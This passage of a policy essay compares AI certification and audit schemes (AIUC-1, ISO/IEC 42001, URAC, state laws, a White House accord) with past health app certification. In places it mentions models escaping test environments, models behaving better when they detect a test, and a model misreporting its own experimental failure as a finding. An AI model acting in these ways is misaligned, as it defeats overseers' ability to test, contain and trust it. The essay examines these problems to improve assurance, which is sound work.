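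The accountants bring auditing experience, but SOC 2 has its own problems. Zeltser writes that auditors' promises of a "fast and easy" report have threatened SOC 2's credibility. The AICPA has also proposed revised criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, welcomes the partnership as a "promising step" but warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it is evaluating. By Sigman's account, AIUC does something close to this when it helps vendors close their gaps and then tests the result. The separate auditor reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the auditor does not run the technical tests.

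### Certificates for organizations

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and routines an organization uses to manage its development or use of AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then checks in a second stage whether the organization manages risks and applies its controls in practice. The certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

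An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's processes, not the behaviour of its models. An auditor may confirm that a company assesses each chatbot's risks before release without testing the chatbot. If the company's assessment misses a danger, the chatbot can give harmful advice while the certificate remains valid. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot was also based on the idea that a well-run company will make good products, but the pilot ended without testing that idea.

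The strength of ISO/IEC 42001 certification is its rules for certifiers. A separate standard, described in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), specifies what certification bodies' auditors must know about AI, how to plan surveillance and how to suspend or withdraw a certificate. National accreditation bodies also check the certifiers. The American body, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, which received its own in May 2025. New certifiers are still joining, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) shows. The owner of AIUC-1, by contrast, accredits that scheme's auditors itself.

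An organization could hold both certificates and would learn more from the two together than from either alone. ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger rules about who may certify, while AIUC-1 provides more direct evidence of what a product does.

URAC, an American body that has accredited health organizations for 35 years, opened an AI programme in September 2025, with one track for developers and another for users such as hospitals. Its chief executive, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC looks at "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool". URAC calls the result accreditation, but strictly speaking it is a certificate for an organization. It does not give patients evidence that a hospital's diagnostic software is accurate.

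About ten organizations had signed up within a few months. Griffin said it was difficult to get more because organizations are unlikely to seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and regulators are unlikely to require it while few organizations have it. Voluntary health app labels have had the same problem.

The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, released a standard for predictive health AI in the same month. The standard doesn't cover generative AI and comes with no badge. Developers declare their own compliance, and the association doesn't know how many use the standard. More encouragingly, industry doesn't always push for weaker rules, at least when anyone can check a product's accuracy. The association tightened an earlier standard's rules for step counters after companies complained that they were too easy to meet.

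BSI's newest schemes, from October 2026, cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A performance scheme should show something about what a model does, but a risk management scheme is mainly about how the product's maker works. A buyer who sees BSI's name on a product therefore needs to ask which scheme it passed.

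### The badges compared

The table answers the same questions about each of the four marks with the fullest public descriptions. A dash means that the sources in the last row do not give a clear answer.

| Question | APA Labs badge | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | URAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, product or organization? | Product | Product, plus the vendor's controls | Organization | Organization |
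| Tests or documents? | Expert evaluation; extent of testing unclear | Both | Documents, then controls in practice | Review of the AI programme, not the tool's code |
| Who pays? | — | Vendor | Organization | Organization |
| Which version? | — | The agent in scope, retested quarterly | No product version | No product version |
| Are results published? | Badge in a public library | Trustmark in a registry, if the vendor adds it | A registry listing, if the organization adds it | — |
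| What triggers withdrawal? | — | — | Certifier's procedures for suspension and withdrawal | — |
| Sources | Spichak | Zeltser; Sigman; Cloud Security Alliance | Cloud Security Alliance; iTeh Standards | Fierce Healthcare |

None of the four certifies a model. Many products can share one model, so a fault in it can affect all of them. A test of one product may miss the fault if that product's filters hide it, while another product with weaker filters remains exposed. Certifying the model alone would not be enough either, because each product adds its own instructions, tools and data.

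The table also shows how little a buyer learns from a badge. An agent that barely passed AIUC-1's tests and one that passed easily can display the same trustmark. The APA Labs badge does have three levels, but a clinician can't tell from even a gold badge whether a chatbot responds well to someone who mentions suicide.

### Evaluations without a pass mark

METR, an independent American evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute test the most advanced models directly to study what they can do and how they behave. Both publish reports, but neither awards a pass mark or badge that a company could put on its website.

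Unlike a pass or fail verdict, a report can explain when and how a model misbehaves, which its developer needs to know to fix the problem.

Reports also have disadvantages. A hospital's purchasing department can check a list for a badge in a minute, but it may not have anyone who can interpret a technical report on a frontier model. Even if it does, the report may not show how the product it is buying will behave, because the model behaves differently inside a product with its own instructions and safeguards.

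Testing a model directly is also difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. Whether an app encrypts a password is a yes-or-no question, but a chatbot can refuse a dangerous request and later answer a slightly reworded version.

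Tests of a model also leave out much of what its developer does. Even if the model is safe, the developer may store it carelessly or ignore its own staff's warnings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends that audits of frontier developers cover information security, internal use of models and safety decisions.

### What state laws require

The strongest of the new state laws is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it each year, and report on new or modified models before deploying them.

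Unlike most badges, the Illinois audits are published, so outsiders can read what the auditor found. But the audits, as the coalition describes them, mainly verify that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows its own framework even if the framework is weak. Such an audit would still be useful, since a company that ignores its promises is a danger in itself, but it would not show that the model is safe.

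California passed two measures on AI auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verifiers. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Registration alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent, so the register's value will depend heavily on the standards the working groups produce.

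Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a law for licensing auditors, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

The Transparency Coalition supports outside audits and helped shape some of these measures. It compares AI auditors to financial auditors, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as proof that auditors risk their reputation. But Andersen approved the accounts despite having a great reputation to lose, and investors found out only after the damage was done. An AI auditor's mistake might take even longer to surface, because an AI company has no equivalent of running out of cash that would expose it.

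### Federal vetting and a draft bill

The US federal government does not yet require developers to undergo any outside assessment. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government spend up to a month checking leading AI models for national security threats before they go on the market, but developers can choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026).

Without at least the general criteria, the public cannot tell whether a model that went through this vetting met a demanding standard or a trivial one. In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to release the framework behind the vetting (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). There may be good reasons to keep some details secret, since describing how the government tests for bioweapons knowledge could help someone evade the test.

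The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft whose sponsors include Representative Lori Trahan, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. It will not bind developers unless Congress passes it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord followed several incidents in which models had reached systems outside their test environments.

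*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that calls for four layers of control. A company's own controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

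The outside assessment under the accord therefore mainly checks whether the company's safeguards work. An assessor may need to test a model to find out whether the monitoring catches bad behaviour, but the model could still have dangerous tendencies that no safeguard was built to detect. The assessor's findings go to the board committee, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish them.

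The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to possible laws later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

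The accord's biggest gap is its lack of standards for auditors. Desai objects that it does not define who is qualified to assess a model, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, and that it does not require auditors to be accredited. One company could give a demanding team full access while another hired a friendly consultant for a narrow review, and both would have kept their promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' work.

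Desai has a commercial interest in this argument. Schellman sells AI audits and ISO certifications, and Fortune, which published the article, notes that the firm provides the accredited services the article discusses. A rule requiring accreditation would probably bring Schellman business and keep out some competitors, perhaps including small research groups that know a lot about models but have never gone through accreditation.

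The objection is still sound, because health app assessors often disagreed even when using the same written questions, and the accord gives its auditors no questions. Accreditation would fix only part of this. An accreditor can check that a firm has trained staff and manages its conflicts of interest, but Intertek was already an established testing company when it passed apps for Happtique that left passwords in plain text.

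## Which lessons carry over to AI, and would current proposals apply them?

Most of what went wrong with health app certification could also go wrong with AI assurance. Developers make untested claims, certificates go out of date, and assessors disagree when the criteria are vague and have reasons to please the companies they assess. AI models are also harder to assess than apps, because they have no single use and may behave differently during a test. Assessors should find it easier to cover the AI market than the app market, since a few companies build most of the leading models. The main proposals for AI assurance mostly address who may assess AI and who pays for the assessment, but settling those two questions would not have been enough to prevent the worst health app failures.

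### Do developers' own claims need testing?

The best evidence against this lesson comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs. The comparison covered the best model Epoch had tested from each developer, all released between 2023 and 2025. Most reported scores were close to Epoch's, and it concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare.

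Self-declaration probably worked for GPQA because the developers had run the test, whereas an app maker could declare its data secure without looking at its traffic. Other people could also run the test, so a developer who inflated a score risked being caught. Outsiders have no such way to check a developer's claim that nobody could steal its model, or that its monitoring would detect dangerous behaviour.

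The narrower lesson for AI is therefore that outside testing matters most for claims that outsiders can't easily check, including many claims about safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". This is slightly exaggerated, because the UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models, but it fairly describes the evidence available to most buyers.

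### How fast certificates age

Epoch also tests whether AI models can do its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results against the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October the two top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements.

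*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on the two companies' next models. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A badge that rated the companies' models equally in October would have misled buyers a few weeks later. The October round had only 11 tasks, so large changes on two or three of them could explain much of the gap. But even AIUC-1's quarterly retests could miss a change like this for weeks.

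Certifiers would also find it harder to keep a copy of what they approved. Most leading models run on their developer's computers, so a certifier would have to rely on the developer to preserve the exact version, along with its instructions and filters. The certifier can keep its own copy only if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

### Do AI evaluators agree?

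AI assessors have even less to guide them than health app assessors did. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that technical standards are still developing, so it is unclear what standards AI systems and their assessors should meet. Health app assessors disagreed when questions were vague, and there is no reason to expect AI assessors to agree more.

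The evidence for AI is less direct than the ISO label's trial and mostly shows whether different measures rank the same models in the same order. The table compares Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, with Epoch's test of office work.

| Epoch's measure | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Index, overall | 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 164 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Index, software engineering | 164 (GPT-6 Astra) | 167 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
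| Office work, October | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Office work, November | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The two November models nearly tie on the index, so a buyer who saw only the index would not know that one did much better at Epoch's work. The index also does not show differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed in software.

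Small gaps on the index mean little. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166, level with a Google model. Epoch presumably recalculates the index as new results come in. The two-point difference is as large as the gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's in the table.

Epoch produced all these figures, and its measures test different things, so they don't show two assessors disagreeing. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, offers a better comparison. Its benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead on Epoch's measure of office work, so two competent evaluators would give different answers to someone asking which model is best.

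The evaluators used different tasks, so both could be right, just as PsyberGuide and ORCHA could both be right when they disagreed about an app. The AI evaluators agree on the narrower question of software engineering, since Kan and colleagues also found OpenAI's newer model weak at it. AI evaluators may well agree more about particular abilities than about overall rankings, which would be a reason to certify models for particular tasks.

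#### Settings and chance

Evaluators who use the same tasks can still get different scores because they set up the model differently. The score may depend on the wording of the prompt, how long the model may work, and the scaffolding, which is the software that gives the model tools and lets it try again. In one of Epoch's tests, for example, Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed the other models so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

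A human evaluator could easily make the same mistake. If a model would normally solve 80% of the tasks, an evaluator who counted those cut-off runs as failures would give the model a score of about 62%, while one with a larger allowance would report about 80%. Certifiers can avoid this discrepancy by fixing the settings, much as an app certifier can specify a test phone. But a fixed setup may underestimate what a determined user can get a model to do, which matters if the test is about dangerous abilities.

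Even if two assessors use identical settings and make no mistakes, they can disagree by chance when a model performs near the pass mark. Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer 90% of the time, and the certifier requires 90 acceptable answers out of 100. Two assessors who each draw 100 questions at random from the same pool will reach different verdicts almost half the time. If the model's true rate were 95%, they would disagree only about 2% of the time. Using more questions would help, and so would publishing the score with its margin of error instead of just a pass.

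Benchmarks can also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight of them, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. The sample is small and may not be typical. As with health apps, close agreement between assessors who use a flawed benchmark would prove little.

#### AI models as graders

The UK AI Security Institute explains that grading by people is expensive and slow, so evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers. This is tempting for a certifier because an automated grader can work through thousands of answers overnight. The nine hours an assessor spent on each app was one of the main obstacles to covering the app market.

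Results for automated graders are mixed so far. *PaperBench*, a benchmark from OpenAI that tests whether AI agents can replicate machine learning papers, compared automated graders with human experts. The best grader had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 means that it passed exactly the same work as the experts. If it wrongly passed as many items as it wrongly failed, about 17 of every 100 items it passed would be ones the experts had failed. That error rate is tolerable when averaging over a large benchmark, but much less so when each wrong pass may be a dangerous answer. The grader used a model from early 2025, and newer models are probably better.

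RAND, an American research organization, reports that automated graders are biased and depart from expert judgement, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields, where a certifier would most need the existing methods to work. Hong's test points to one such bias, since the models preferred their own work to better work by people.

This kind of bias can also make agreement between certifiers misleading, because two certifiers who use the same automated grader will agree almost perfectly and share its errors. *Skewed Score*, a paper published by the AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that estimates a grader's bias while analysing that grader's results. Certifiers could also follow the study of apps for bipolar disorder and require every grader, human or automated, to match a set of expert answers before grading begins.

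### Pressure on assessors when there are few customers

The payment problem carries over and is probably worse for frontier models. TRUSTe had around 1,550 members, so refusing to renew one seal would have cost it very little. Mascellino reports that only six companies signed the White House accord. An auditor that charged all six the same fee would lose a sixth of its income if one of them left.

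Evaluators who accept no fees can still be dependent in other ways. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published minimum conditions for independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions have serious gaps. The employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The conditions also can't remove evaluators' fear of losing access to the next model if they write a harsh report.

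Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a hypothetical evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company under evaluation. The example shows what the rules would allow, but it isn't evidence that anyone has softened a report for such a reason. Still, the rules could close some of these gaps with little effort, for example by requiring a waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have assessed.

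Some evaluators depend less on official relationships with developers. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that losing these relationships would be a "bummer" for Redwood but not a threat to its existence. But an organization with no official relationship will usually have less access to the model.

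### What has no equivalent in health apps

Unlike a health app, a general model has no single use to test. It may write a poem for one user and advise the next on a drug dose, so passing a test in one area is weak evidence about another. Certifying products built on the model avoids some of this problem, since a product such as a customer service agent has a narrower purpose. But product certification doesn't help people who ask a general chatbot a medical question.

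A model may also pick up signs that it is being tested and behave better than usual, even if nobody at the company intended this. An app sends the same traffic whether or not someone is recording it, unless its maker has programmed it to cheat. A second assessor would not help if the model recognized both tests. Both teams would miss the same faults, so the method of estimating hidden faults from the overlap between their lists would give far too low a number.

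Outsiders also have less access to AI systems than to health apps. Smith needed only a phone and some software to expose Happtique's apps, and the hackers who found the German flaws did not need the makers' permission. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but outsiders can't examine its training data or a model that the company uses only internally. According to the UK Government, companies may refuse to share such information to protect trade secrets, or may fear that sharing too much will put their systems at risk. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried secure enclaves, protected environments in which an assessor can test a model without taking away a copy. Without something like this, AI assurance loses much of the outside scrutiny that caught the worst failures in health apps.

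The worst harms from AI are also larger. If a certified health app leaks data, the certifier can withdraw its badge and the developer can fix the app. But if a model helps someone carry out a major cyberattack, withdrawing its certificate does nothing for the victims. Checks before release therefore matter more for AI, where learning mainly from failures, as the health app schemes did, would be too dangerous.

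Assessing every major AI model would take far less work than assessing every health app. Suppose that six developers each release a major model every month, and that assessing one takes 1,000 hours, more than 100 times as long as assessing an app. Assessing them all would take 72,000 hours a year, or the work of about 45 people, compared with about three million hours to review every health app once. The developers could easily pay for this, although finding 45 people with the right skills would be harder. Assessing every product built on those models as well would again create more work than reviewers could handle, as happened with the NHS libraries.

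### The main proposals

The UK Government's roadmap considers three ways to raise the quality of assessors. The government could certify or register individuals who have the right skills, certify an assessor's processes (such as its method for testing a model's performance), or accredit whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals, judging the market too immature for the other two options, and planned a consortium to write a code of ethics and a list of the skills they need.

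The roadmap's objections to certifying processes are serious. Methods are still changing, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for a firm to improve its methods. Certification could also shut out small firms. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT product security, it takes six months to a year on average. But waiting also seems risky, because the government counts 524 companies in a market worth about £1 billion and acknowledges that the quality of what they sell is unclear. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

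The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign each company an auditor. This is the most direct answer to the payment problem, because an auditor would no longer need to please a developer to get its next contract.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, companies could leave if they disliked the results, unless a law or their customers required them to stay. Second, the government would directly oversee the clearinghouse, although the federation warns that Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A president who favoured one developer might try to influence which auditor that developer gets.

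Advocates of frontier audits have also suggested assurance levels. The lowest would be a short audit with limited access, and the highest would be continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers would then know how thorough the audit was, which few health app badges showed.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, lists eight factors that effective assessment requires but does not propose a scheme of its own. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

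### Would they have caught the health app failures?

The table shows how each proposal would apply to four failures: unencrypted personal data in apps that Happtique certified or the first NHS library listed, depression and anxiety apps that the library listed without outcome data, contradictory ratings of the brain training app Peak, and listings that stayed up after an app had changed or declined.

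| Proposal | Unencrypted data | Missing evidence | Conflicting ratings | Outdated listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered individuals (UK) | Perhaps at Happtique, not at the NHS | No | Partly | No |
| Certified processes (UK) | Yes, if the scheme requires a security test | No | Mostly | No |
| Accredited firms (UK) | Unlikely | No | Slightly | No |
| Federal clearinghouse | Only if its standards require the right tests | Only if its standards require evidence | Hidden, not resolved | Probably, if fees fund repeat audits |
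| Assurance levels | At the higher levels | Only if the audit covers benefits | Partly explained | At the highest level |
| Scope that covers the main harms, as the Center for Democracy and Technology urges | Yes, if assessors also test | Yes | No | No |

A registered security specialist might have noticed that Happtique's tests would miss unencrypted data. Nobody tested the security of the apps in the first NHS library, so better-qualified testers would not have helped there. The clearinghouse would have stopped Happtique from choosing its own tester, but another firm with the same test plan would have passed the same apps. A certified process would have been the most reliable of the UK options, because the test method would have been written down for an expert to criticize.

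Most of the proposals would have missed the lack of evidence that apps work. A well-trained assessor with no conflict of interest will still pass an untested depression app if the scheme doesn't require evidence that it works. Someone has to decide to include that requirement in the criteria, and the warning about neglected harms applies to that decision. Certificates for a company's AI management have the same gap.

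The MARS studies and the early rounds of the ISO trial suggest that common training and common processes would both have reduced the conflicts between ratings. The clearinghouse would have hidden those conflicts without making verdicts more reliable, because each developer would get one auditor and buyers would see one verdict. But it could measure how often auditors disagree by assigning a second auditor to a random tenth of its audits, and publish the results, at an extra cost of about 10%.

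The clearinghouse would have helped most with outdated listings. PsyberGuide ran out of money, and the NHS could not keep up with its reviews, so steady fee income and a single shared record would have been an improvement. Continuous audits at the highest assurance level would also catch changes, although no health app scheme ever managed audits that demanding. Certifying assessors would not fix outdated listings unless the scheme also required assessors to repeat their reviews.

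*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for assessors to follow. It includes interview questions for everyone from a company's leaders to the people its system affects, a rubric of good practice at each stage of development, and a template for the final report. The framework covers both how a company built the system and how well it works, so an assessor who used it properly should notice missing evidence.

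Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts, who were mostly positive. But the team carried out both trials itself, so they don't show whether another assessor would reach the same conclusions. The framework also relies on good processes leading to good systems without testing whether they do, a question the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot left open. The team acknowledges that the framework needs larger and longer studies.

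### The case against badges

Some of the health app record suggests that it would be better not to have badges for AI. A badge can do harm even if the products that carry it are slightly better, because people may trust it too much. Suppose that 10% of mental health chatbots are dangerous, but only 8% of those with a badge. If 1,000 people would confide in a chatbot if there were no badges, about 100 would get a dangerous one. If the badge persuades 2,000 people to confide in a chatbot that carries it, about 160 will. The rest may benefit, so the badge could still do more good than harm, but more people would be using a dangerous chatbot.

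Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, warns that if an audit leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. TRUSTe's seal misled website visitors in the same way.

A badge can also shield a developer whose product causes harm, because the company can cite it as proof that it took care, even if the assessor never looked at the part that failed. Vague language about outside testing makes this easier. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, explains that some outside assessors check a developer's conclusions with a different method, while others provide extra expertise or staff for the developer's own tests. A developer could call both "third-party assessment" in a press release, although only the first is a check on the developer.

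Miranda Bogen, a co-author of the Center for Democracy and Technology's essay and a former lead on responsible AI at Meta, accepts outside assessment but wants more from it. She argues that testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The German app directory supports her point, because manufacturers had to prove that their apps had a benefit to keep their income from insurers.

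The main reply is that without a badge, buyers would have to trust the developer. Soder, of the European think tank interface, argues that outside assessments of general-purpose models would reassure the many companies that build on them. The argument is strong because a small company that adds a chatbot to its website can't inspect the underlying model and has little power to demand answers from its developer. Epoch's comparison of GPQA scores weakens the reply a little, since developers' claims can be accurate when others can check them. But the company couldn't learn from a GPQA score whether the chatbot is safe with a distressed customer.

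The reply is a better argument for outside assessment than for a simple pass mark. Desai recommends that reports state what the assessor did and did not examine. A badge could do some of this by showing the version tested, the date, the kind of test and the most important exclusions. If the badge for a mental health chatbot showed that nobody had tested the chatbot's responses to suicidal users, a hospital would at least know to ask about them.
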